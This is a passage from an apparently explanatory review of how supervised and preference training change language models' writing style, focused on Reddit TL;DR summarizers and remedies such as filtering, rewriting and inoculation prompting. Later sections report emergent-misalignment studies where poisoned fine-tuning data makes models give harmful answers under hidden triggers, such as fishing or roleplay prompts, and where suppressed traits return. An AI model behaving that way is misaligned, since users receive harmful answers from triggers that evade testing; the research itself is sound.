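$B$ is a model's overall score, and lower is better. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 did best, with a total shift about as large as that between the two parts of a human text. Most models moved the texts towards informational writing and explicit reference but reproduced the narrative dimension well.

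For Czech, the researchers used 137 features and eight dimensions from an existing analysis of the language. The best model scored close to 40 in Czech, which the worst models in English barely exceeded. The gap is probably real, since some models couldn't write usable Czech. But the two scores aren't on the same scale, because a total over eight dimensions tends to be larger than one over six, and a standard error also depends on the number of texts.

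The Czech results provide little evidence about tuning, because no real base model produced usable text. The closest substitute was GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which continues a text without a conversation, but the model had already been through preference training.

### Rankings that change with the register

A model that continues 500 words of a blog can imitate the blog's style directly. Nieth and colleagues instead tested how seven tuned models write when given only a description of the situation, such as the topic and the people taking part. The tests covered five registers: conversation, academic introductions, wikiHow instructions, r/WritingPrompts stories and BBC news. A TL;DR prompt falls between these two designs because it contains the poster's own writing but no example of a TL;DR.

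To compare a model with people, the researchers used the maximum mean discrepancy, which takes account of how texts vary as well as their average. They represented each text by its 67 standardised rates and used a function $k(x,y)$ that is close to 1 when two texts are similar and close to 0 when they are very different. For a set of human texts $X$ and a set of model texts $Y$, the squared distance is

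$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{mean} k(x,x') + \operatorname{mean} k(y,y') - 2\operatorname{mean} k(x,y)$$

The first two terms measure how similar the texts in each set are to one another, and the last measures how similar the sets are. If a model's texts had the right average but were all alike, the second term would be too large and the distance would be above zero.

Two random samples of 600 human texts were almost always within about 0.0025 of each other. Every model was further than that from the human texts in every register, but the ranking of the models varied by register and wasn't determined by size. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen came closest in conversation, Reddit fiction and news, while the Swiss model Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and instructions. A developer therefore can't choose a model for summarizing Reddit posts by its ranking on news.

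Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only slightly. Llama 8B was an exception, as examples brought its output much closer to human fiction and news. In conversation, one example helped it more than two or three did.

### Does tuning remove register or substitute one?

The results suggest that tuning is more likely to substitute one register for others than to remove register altogether. Substitution would shift a model's writing towards recognisable features wherever it was used, while removal would make the model write the same way in every situation. Reinhart and colleagues describe the tuned models' style as noun-heavy and dense with information, which is normal in academic prose and out of place in a film script. Nieth and colleagues found more participial clauses and nominalizations in almost every model and register they tested.

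The new register is conversational as well as academic. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares how well base and post-trained models predict existing text. The post-trained versions of Llama and OLMo were worse than the base versions overall but better at predicting conversational phrases, as one would expect of models trained to chat. A chatbot's answer can combine a friendly opening with dense explanation, so its register may be a mixture that was rare before chatbots.

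Models also keep some ability to adapt to how a request is worded. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests in standard English and rewrote each one in informal English, formal English and six regional or ethnic varieties. They gave these to models from ten series whose developers had released every stage of training. They then calculated the ratio of how much a model's replies differed to how much the requests differed. A ratio of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests, and 0 means the wording made no difference.

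| OLMo-2-7B, an open model | British spelling |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.171 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.120 |
| After preference training | 0.058 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.060 |

After preference training, the ratio for informal English was 0.009, so this model hardly responded to a casual tone. It still became more formal when the user did, with a ratio of 0.141. Preference training therefore mostly stopped the model from becoming informal when users did.

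The model could still write informally when asked. When explicitly asked for African American English, the preference-trained OLMo-2-7B used that variety's features at 57 per cent of the rate in authentic texts, compared with about 1 per cent in its ordinary replies. This is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that later training mainly selects among styles a model has already learned. The result doesn't show that the imitation is good, and Kou and colleagues note that imitation on request can increase stereotyping.

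Prompts don't always restore human variation so easily. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's style varied across registers differently from people's, and that prompting only marginally reduced some of its stylistic differences.

A shift away from interactive language can also suit the task. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), first-person pronouns and contractions help distinguish students' reports from both experts' writing and models' text. A developer who wants summaries for outsiders might welcome fewer of these features.

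These results come from models trained to be general assistants, but a TL;DR model learns from different demonstrations. Its supervised stage should move it towards Reddit's involved, first-person style, so it won't necessarily use more nominalizations just because ChatGPT does.

### Why base and tuned models are hard to compare

Recent base models may have learned from web pages that older chatbots wrote. If so, they already have some of the tuned style, and comparing them with their tuned versions will understate the effect of tuning. Milička and colleagues included davinci-002 for this reason, describing it as the last OpenAI base model without such text in its training data. Davinci-002 did especially well on the third dimension, where most models became too explicit. But training on synthetic text doesn't always move a model's style far from human writing. Qwen's developers used a great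 deal of it, and Qwen's writing was still the closest to people's in three of the five registers that Nieth and colleagues tested.

Prompts can affect a model's style as much as training does. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo either a short instruction to continue the text or the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with the short one. Base models are also sensitive to format. Kou and colleagues report a ratio of 0.413 for informal English when base OLMo-2-7B received requests in a chat format, but a table in the same paper gives 0.023, presumably for a different format. Both are higher than the 0.009 after preference training, but 0.413 implies that tuning changed the model much more than 0.023 does.

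Some differences are by-products of the procedure. Tuned Llama models overused the word "continuation" partly because they began some answers by announcing that a continuation would follow. The smaller base model appeared to overuse the name "Deborah", mainly because it repeated the name 308 times in a single text.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compares opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with paragraphs written by base models from 2023 and by newer tuned models. The newer models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and word types. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up about a third of the journalists' text, 35 to 39 per cent of the older models' and 1 to 4 per cent of the newer models'.

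Tuning may have caused much of this, but the researchers also changed the prompt. The older models continued a headline and the first three words of the article, while the newer ones were told to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of several sentences. The newer models also came from a later generation, and most were larger. The journalists' own writing hardly changed between the two periods, which rules out a change in the news as the explanation but doesn't separate the effect of tuning from the effects of the other differences.

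Comparisons between model families have the same weakness. Nieth and colleagues suggest that tuning may partly explain why Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human text in four of the five registers than Llama 3.3, tuned on more than 10 million. But the two models also differ in pretraining data and design, and models from the same family tended to resemble one another even when their sizes were very different.

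The choice of measure also affects the result. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports that 13 models, including base models, each differed from people on at least 15 of 24 stylistic features. It counts any difference above 10 per cent, so a base model that differs slightly on many features can score nearly as badly as a tuned model that differs greatly. The result is therefore compatible with the smaller gaps Reinhart and colleagues found for base models.

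Open models released at every training stage avoid many of these problems, but their results still differ. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, as OLMo-2 models write stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3 per cent and preference training by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9 and 25.6 per cent. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, also found that stories by OLMo-2 and another model, Zephyr, became more predictable after each stage. Both stages can clearly narrow a model's writing, but a developer has to measure how much each one narrows it in a particular model.

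### Pretraining on a single register

Training otherwise identical models from scratch on different registers is a cleaner way to test the effect of register. Myntti and colleagues did this with models of 1.71 billion parameters, each trained on up to 100 billion tokens from web pages that a classifier had sorted by register. The registers included discussion forums, the closest to Reddit.

The model trained on forum discussions performed worse on average than models trained on instructions, descriptions, opinion or narrative. Mixtures of registers did better than any single register, and the best mixtures combined instructions, descriptions and opinion. Adding forum discussions to a mixture lowered its average score, but the forum text may not be the cause. Every mixture gave its registers equal shares, so adding forum discussions also reduced the amount of the other registers.

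The tests didn't measure style, but a model trained only on forums presumably writes like a forum user. It would be more useful to know how much of the style learned in pretraining survives fine-tuning. Researchers could find out by fine-tuning the forum model and the instructions model on the same plain summaries, then counting Biber's features in their output.

### An audit for TL;DR models

To trace a TL;DR model's habits to a stage of training, a researcher needs the base model, the supervised model and the preference-trained model from the same series. An audit could then have five steps:

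1. Label a random sample of posters' TL;DRs as summaries, requests for help, jokes or other types, allowing more than one label. People should do this, because simple tests such as searching for question marks make too many mistakes.
2. Have each model summarize the same new posts with the same prompt, length limit and temperature. Label these summaries in the same way, without telling the labellers who or what wrote them.
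3. Count the same features in the posts, the posters' TL;DRs and each model's summaries. Include Biber's features and conventions that depend on position, such as a closing question.
4. Ask people who haven't seen the post to write down what they understand from each summary, then check their notes against the post for missing context.
5. Compare each stage with the one before it, separately for each subreddit and type of TL;DR.

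The table shows how the results might look, using invented figures for an advice forum.

| Text | Ends with a question | First-person pronouns per 1,000 words | Lacks context an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 45% | 95 | |
| Posters' TL;DRs | 40% | 70 | 30% |
| Base model | 15% | 40 | 25% |
| Supervised model | 42% | 72 | 32% |
| Preference-trained model | 55% | 75 | 12% |

In this example, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of closing questions from 15 to 42 per cent, close to the posters' 40 per cent, so the model probably learned the habit from them. With 1,000 posts, the margin of error for a share near 40 per cent is about 3 points, so the difference between the model and the posters could be chance. The preference stage then strengthened the habit. It also corrected most of the missing context but had little effect on pronouns.

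Using the labels from the first two steps to count each type of text separately prevents the common mistake of reading a change in the mixture of types as a change in how the model writes. Suppose that summaries and jokes are equally long, and that summaries have 80 first-person pronouns per 1,000 words while jokes have 40. If the share of jokes falls from 25 to 10 per cent, the overall rate rises from 70 to 76, even though the model writes summaries and jokes exactly as it did before.

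The audit should sample at temperatures of both 1 and 0, since a low temperature can exaggerate a majority habit. Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature on style, but GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode did very well at 1 and came second to last at 0. Samples at 1 show what the model learned, while those at 0 show what users of Stiennon and colleagues' models would have seen.

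A summary can also copy a conventional phrase directly from the post. To account for copying, Kou and colleagues ignored any sequence of four or more words that also appeared in the user's request. The same rule would exclude most copied phrases in TL;DRs, but it would miss the single word "thanks" in the beach summary. For shorter phrases, the researcher could check whether the model also adds them when the post doesn't contain them.

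Automatic counts need checking by hand, especially for Reddit text. Kou and colleagues found that their programs overcounted dialect features in users' requests, so they ran the programs only on models' replies, where the errors affected replies to both versions of a request equally and cancelled out. Errors wouldn't cancel in a comparison between posts and summaries. Programs designed for complete sentences may also make mistakes on TL;DRs that drop their subjects or articles.

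The audit can also detect changes that don't appear in the output. Take two summaries of post $x$ that are identical except that $y_q$ ends with a question and $y_p$ does not. The effect of a training stage on the closing question is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(y_q \mid x)}{p_{\text{after}}(y_p \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(y_q \mid x)}{p_{\text{before}}(y_p \mid x)}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the stage made the question relatively more likely. If preference training reached its optimum, $\Delta$ would equal the difference between the two summaries' reward scores, divided by $\beta$. The r/tifu TL;DRs to which Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" would make suitable pairs, each with and without the question.

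Kou and colleagues used a similar measure and found a difference that wasn't visible in the replies alone. After preference training, models answered nearly everyone in standard English. But when the researchers adjusted for how likely each reply already was, they found that the training had favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish in all ten series. In one series, the unadjusted figures showed the opposite. The same adjustment would matter for TL;DRs, because a training stage may raise the probability of unlikely text in general. Kou and colleagues' comparison mixes spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so it can't show that the varieties' social prestige caused the difference.

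Making such pairs is harder when the habit affects more than the last sentence. A researcher could ask a model to rewrite a TL;DR in a neutral style, but this might also change the content. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three models polished Reddit posts and scientific papers, and 87 per cent of the results scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the originals. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, across more than 880,000 texts, models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning.

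*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model reversing a student's argument when it was supposed to correct only the grammar. The student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the disadvantages, and the model wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. A similarity score could easily miss the reversal because the two sentences share most of their words. Researchers should therefore check that both texts in a pair make the same claims before using the pair to measure style.

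No published study seems to have done this audit on TL;DR models. Kou and colleagues come closest, but they follow chat models answering requests and don't examine jokes, closing questions or missing context. For TL;DR models, the nearest equivalent is Stiennon and colleagues' measurement of copying at all three stages. Most of the change in copying came with supervised fine-tuning, but no similar figures exist for the conventions that posters brought to their TL;DRs.

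## Ways to keep the task and drop the convention

A developer who finds an unwanted habit in a model can discard the demonstrations that show it, rewrite them, or add a label to their prompts that accounts for it. Preference training can also make a convention rarer, but only after the supervised model has learned it. How well each change to the demonstrations works depends largely on how many of the writers follow the convention.

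### Selecting demonstrations

Stiennon and colleagues filtered the Reddit data in two rounds. In the first, which covered the posts, they removed nearly 20,000 duplicates, all comments, and every post from a subreddit that was not on their list of generally understandable ones. They also removed posts that were too long for the model, posts on topics such as suicide, and posts whose titles began with "Edit" or "Update", which usually continue an earlier post that the reader needs to have seen. This left 287,790 posts.

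In the second round, the researchers filtered the posts by their summaries. They removed TL;DRs that began with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", contained too much swearing, or fell outside the range of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, or 43 per cent. They set the length limits partly to compare summaries of similar length later, and partly because they had noticed that TL;DRs under 16 tokens were usually poor. The method takes little human work, because a program can apply nearly all the rules once somebody has chosen the subreddits.

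These rules catch some conventions by accident. "Clever canine counters caper" would fail two of them, because it is too short and it ended a comment. The question about an AeroPress grinder is also too short. But no rule concerns first-person writing, closing questions or missing context, and the beach TL;DR passed every rule. The choice of subreddits probably even made closing questions more common.

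The reward model's lower scores for the discarded TL;DRs are fairly weak evidence that those TL;DRs were worse, because the model tended to score long summaries higher and the rules had removed every TL;DR under 24 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues paid more attention to style when they chose the 1,000 examples for LIMA. They let a program select answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, because they thought those answers were close enough to a helpful assistant's style. They chose from Reddit by hand because its most popular replies were often jokes or trolling. They took only the questions from r/AskReddit, 70 in all, and used them for testing because they didn't trust the top answers. For training, they took 150 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, along with the stories or poems written in reply.

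"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" took the top answer to a Stack Exchange question if it had a score of at least 10. A program then discarded answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers that used words such as "I" or "my", and answers that referred to other answers or to the site. The rule about other answers deals with missing context, because someone who sees a single answer can't look up the one it mentions. The first-person rule would work badly on TL;DRs, because it would discard many good summaries and miss first-person ones that drop the subject, such as the beach TL;DR, which contains neither "I" nor "my".

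To test the filters, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the two models' answers from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered answers scored 0.5 points higher.

This test can't separate style from quality, because the unfiltered set dropped all the rules at once. Its answers could be unpopular, very short, written in the first person or dependent on another answer, and any of these could explain the half-point difference. Length is a particular problem because a model trained only on answers of at least 1,200 characters will tend to write long ones, which a grader may prefer whatever their style. A better test would train four models on answers of similar length, using the vote threshold alone, the style rules alone, both or neither. It would also need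 a count of first-person answers, since a helpfulness score doesn't show whether the model stopped writing as "I".

Filters miss some examples, and these can still affect the model's behaviour in the situations they came from. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful text also behaves badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful answer to general questions, such as how to make money quickly. But 4.3 per cent of its answers were harmful when the question mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

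A summarizer trained mostly on plain summaries might likewise still write joke summaries of posts that resemble those on r/tifu, and a test on r/relationships posts would not reveal this.

Selecting examples that don't follow the convention works best when there are plenty of them. OpenAI had enough transcripts without speakers' names to fine-tune Whisper on them, which stopped it from inventing names. Selection can't remove a convention that every poster follows, because any TL;DRs left in the training data will still follow it.

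### Rewriting the references

Suppose 80 of every 100 TL;DRs on a storytelling forum are jokes and the rest are summaries, and a filter finds half of the jokes. Deleting the jokes it finds leaves 40 jokes among 60 TL;DRs, or 67 per cent. Rewriting them as summaries leaves 40 jokes among 100. If a single token determines whether a TL;DR is a joke or a summary, a well-fitted model at temperature zero would write only jokes after the deletion and only summaries after the rewriting.

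Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, found a large difference of this kind with harmful advice. The training data combined 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice with the same number of ordinary chat examples. Epifano chose some of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or had another model replace them with correct answers to the same questions. A model fine-tuned on the unchanged data gave misaligned answers to 28.5 per cent of a set of general questions.

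| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10 per cent could be chance, since Epifano trained only three models for each condition. At 25 and 50 per cent, rewriting clearly did better than deletion. Rewriting also improved the answers to new medical questions. When Epifano changed a quarter of the bad answers, scores on those questions were 12.9 points higher out of 100 after rewriting than after deletion.

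Deletion probably did so little because nearly all the medical advice left in the data was still bad. In a further test that fits this explanation, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. Misaligned answers fell to 23.1 per cent in the first three training runs, about halfway between the results for deletion and rewriting, so training on good answers to the original questions may have helped too.

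When the rewriter paraphrased a tenth of the bad answers without changing their claims, the rate stayed at about its original level (29.6 per cent). The unwanted part here was the advice itself, but some TL;DR conventions, such as first-person writing, are matters of wording, so a paraphrase might be enough for those.

The closest evidence on Reddit summaries comes from Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They hired people to write an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens for each of several thousand posts. Evaluators preferred these summaries to the posters' own TL;DRs 72 per cent of the time. The instructions limited length but apparently set no rule about voice or closing questions, so the result doesn't show which conventions the new writers dropped.

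Training on better references did not produce an equally good model. Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 5,000 of the new summaries, and its output beat human-written summaries of this kind only 28.9 per cent of the time. The reward model's formula for converting score gaps into win rates allows a rough comparison with the Reddit posters. The new summaries' 72 per cent win rate over the posters' own corresponds to a gap of 0.94, and the model's 28.9 per cent win rate corresponds to a gap of −0.90. These gaps nearly cancel, so the model was about level with the posters.

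The 13-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on the original TL;DRs won 43 per cent of its comparisons with the posters' own summaries. The new references may account for some of Scheurer and colleagues' improvement on that figure, but so may their far larger model. They also sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of 0, which probably made their model's summaries worse. They didn't fine-tune the same model on the original TL;DRs, a comparison that would have shown how much the new references helped.

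Collecting the data and evaluating the models cost $40,000, or about $6 for each of the 6,398 posts. The $40,000 also paid for comparisons, written feedback and evaluations, so replacing all 123,169 TL;DRs would cost less than the roughly $770,000 this rate implies.

A model can do the rewriting for less money. Scheurer and colleagues had a model write a summary, asked a person to name its most important fault, and had the model write five revisions and choose the one that best dealt with the fault. GPT-3 fine-tuned on these revisions won 31.3 per cent of its comparisons, slightly more than the version fine-tuned on summaries written by people, although the people's summaries were generally better. The revisions were easier for GPT-3 to predict, which may have made them easier to learn from. The difference in win rates is small, however, and each figure has a margin of error of 1.7 points.

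The new model will also learn the rewriter's habits. When Scheurer and colleagues compared ways of choosing among the five revisions, the longest revision beat a randomly chosen one 65 per cent of the time, while the revision chosen by their own method did so 56 per cent of the time. A developer who kept whichever rewritten summaries people preferred would therefore probably teach the model to fill all 48 tokens. OpenAI's synthetic image captions had a similar problem.

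People who write new references also bring their own habits. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of LIMA's answers themselves and tried to keep a uniform tone. Many of these answers acknowledge the question before answering it, which suits a chatbot but would waste space in a summary.

A rewriter may also change the content when it should change only the style. In one of Epifano's paraphrases, "often considered harmless" became "completely safe", although the rewriter was told to preserve every claim. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) offers a way to look for such changes. The researchers ask models to polish scientific claims without changing the meaning, for example by matching the style of a particular conference. They then measure how much the rewriting changes a fact-checking model's estimate of whether the evidence supports the claim. A developer could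 check a rewritten TL;DR against its post in the same way.

Strict instructions can also remove useful information. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a rewriter that deletes claims that seem to fall outside the trained model's knowledge, so that the model won't learn to guess. One answer correctly identified lyrics from "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the model kept attributing them to a U2 song, so the rewriter replaced the whole answer with a refusal. A rewriter told to remove every doubtful detail from a TL;DR could leave out context that an outsider needs.

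### Labelling the convention in the prompt

Selecting and rewriting both change the texts the model learns to write. A developer can instead leave the texts unchanged and add a label to the prompt, so that the model connects the convention with the label. The subreddit's name in the TL;DR prompt already does this to some extent, and Kumar and colleagues found that such names helped models adapt to each community.

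Labelling training text by source or type dates back to at least 2019, when Keskar and colleagues trained the language model CTRL on text that began with a control code. Korbak and colleagues (2023) marked pretraining text as good or bad according to human preferences, then had the model generate the good kind. Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning does the same with demonstrations, using labels for qualities such as humour. With these labels, the training loss is lowest when the model matches the texts under each label separately, so training on jokes labelled as humorous doesn't make jokes more common under other labels.

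Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inoculation Prompting* that these methods need data that somebody has already sorted. Their own method adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, and omits it when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, were testing the same idea independently, and the two groups agreed on a name when they learned of each other's work.

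In their simplest example, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to short mathematics questions in Spanish, all in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals, even for unrelated requests. The researchers then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" as a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Without that prompt, the new model answered in English but still often in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

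Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. The training loss shows how this could work. Let $s$ be the probability that the model chooses Spanish, and let $z$ be the log odds of that choice. The choice adds $-\log s$ to the loss, and a small increase in $z$ reduces the loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log s}{\partial z} = 1 - s$$

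Suppose the model would choose Spanish 0.1 per cent of the time without the prompt and 95 per cent of the time with it. The chance of it not choosing Spanish then falls from 0.999 to 0.05, so the pressure to learn Spanish becomes about 20 times weaker. The pressure to learn capitals stays about the same, because the prompt doesn't make capitals more likely.

Several results support this account. When a model was trained on insecure code, a prompt describing the code's hidden faults reduced emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that left them out did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as directly telling the model to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that produced a behaviour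 more strongly before training usually did more to prevent the model from learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

However, the loss doesn't determine how the model writes without the prompt. In the Spanish and capitals example, every training prompt included the instruction, so a model that used capitals only after seeing the instruction would have fitted the data equally well. This may be why GPT-4.1 learned capitals less well when the prompt mentioned Spanish. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, didn't have this problem.

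A second experiment avoids the difficulty. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. When they trained it without any added prompt, it later used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When they added the prompt about Spanish only to the Spanish answers, the model later answered in French whenever the prompt was absent. All the training examples without the prompt were in French, so the data did determine which language the model should use in that case.

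Joking TL;DRs are like this mixture, because many contain a joke instead of a summary, and a developer could label only those. First-person writing is more like the Spanish in the capitals example, because it appears throughout the same texts the model learns to summarize from.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on 24,000 replies from Reddit's r/changemyview that were both persuasive and abusive. They wanted the model to learn the persuasion without the abuse, so the training prompts asked for a mean or harassing reply. With four of the five prompts, the model became less abusive than one that was trained normally and asked for a respectful reply only after training. Those four prompts also made its replies slightly more persuasive, though this may only reflect a bias toward polite replies in the model that scored them.

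The prompt's wording mattered. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply worked better than asking for a "harassing" one, and asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system didn't work. On another task, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective. Early experiments suggested that the protection on the Reddit data weakened with longer training.

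Inoculation prompting takes little effort, because it needs no new answers, and it has worked outside small experiments. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent during the training of a production model.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated and extended seven of the original experiments. In their version of the Spanish and capitals example, the prompt suppressed both traits. In several experiments, training with an irrelevant sentence in the prompt also weakened what the model had learned, apparently because the model tied its new behaviour to the exact prompt. Varying the prompt's wording usually restored the wanted trait but often brought back some of the unwanted one.

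On the r/changemyview data, adding irrelevant sentences to the training prompt also reduced abuse, though inoculation prompts reduced it more on average. Some of the original result may therefore come from changing the prompt between training and testing. Riché and Warncke ran each condition only once, so they can't say how much.

A suppressed trait can also return. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked its name in the format of those 90 questions, the model answered Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts nearly eliminated this in nine of ten training runs. But when the researchers included the same sentence in test prompts, the model gave the name almost every time.

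The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the name back, in up to 90 per cent of replies for some of the trained models and in none for others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back. Asking a TL;DR model not to joke could therefore conceivably produce more jokes. The problem depends on the wording of the training prompt, since with a different one the name returned only under very similar prompts.

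Who wrote the training text matters too. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the false answers, GPT-4.1 later gave harmful replies to general questions about 22 per cent of the time under the training prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was about 12 per cent, and harmless prompts with similar wording had no effect. Self-written answers did not have this advantage with every model. TL;DRs are probably the harder case, because people wrote them.

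A made-up label doesn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a special token with no ordinary meaning, but all the related prompts the researchers tested increased misalignment, even though none contained the token. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring a trait back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produces. This finding may help developers identify such prompts before release.

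Labels also have little effect when the model doesn't connect them to the behaviour they describe. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned base models, which may not follow an instruction to write like a Reddit user. An example might work better than an instruction. Wichers and colleagues got some of their best results with a base model by putting an example of the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt.

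Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. They train one adapter to produce only the unwanted trait, freeze it, and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the real data. Then they discard the first. For TL;DRs, the first adapter could learn Reddit's style from other Reddit writing. In three experiments where prompts couldn't reliably produce the unwanted trait, adapters still suppressed it. In separate tests, the simplest version created fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did. But averaged over all nine experiments, that version kept less of the wanted trait, and the results varied too much to show how large the overall improvement is.

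A label can't supply information that the references leave out. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* makes a similar point about models that agree with users' false claims. Inoculation prompting can make these models agree less often, but they rarely go on to give the correct answer. Likewise, telling a summarizer during training that TL;DRs omit context may make it less likely to omit context, but it won't teach the model which facts an outsider needs.

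### When some people want the convention

These results suggest that the right method depends on the convention. The table gives likely rather than measured effects on a TL;DR model, because nobody seems to have compared all three methods on one.

| Convention | Selecting | Rewriting | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke in place of a summary | Works if a person or program can recognise the jokes | Works, but the joke disappears | Works if only the jokes have the label |
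| Closing question | Works, but leaves fewer posts that ask for advice | Can turn the question into a statement of what the poster wants | Works if only TL;DRs with questions have the label |
| First-person writing | Leaves too little data | Works with a simple instruction | Uncertain, because the habit occurs in the summaries themselves |
| Missing context | Needs readers who haven't seen the post | Can add the missing facts | Can't add them |

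The choice also depends on whether anyone will want the convention later. A person who uses a model to summarize legal questions doesn't want punchlines, but someone writing a comic story may want the model to know how Reddit users end such stories. Selecting removes the joking TL;DRs from training for both people, though the model could still joke because its pretraining data included plenty of jokes. Zhou and colleagues partly avoided this problem by keeping the stories and poems from r/WritingPrompts, where the prompt shows that the user wants creative writing.

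Rewriting has the same effect as selecting if the developer discards the originals. Labelling keeps the jokes in the training data, so a user can ask for them by including the label. Tan and colleagues found that suppressed traits were easy to bring back by prompting, which is a risk with harmful behaviour but useful with humour. However, prompting doesn't always bring a trait back fully. When Wichers and colleagues asked their inoculated r/changemyview model for a mean reply, it was less abusive than a model trained without inoculation.

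A developer who can afford it could combine rewriting and labelling. Each post would appear twice in the training data, once with a plain summary and no label, and once with the poster's own TL;DR and a label such as "as the poster would write it on r/tifu". The unlabelled examples would then show the model what to do by default, as the French answers did, even for a convention that every poster follows. The plain summaries could also include the missing context. The developer would still need to test the model on prompts that resemble the label, such as a request for a serious summary of a post from r/tifu.
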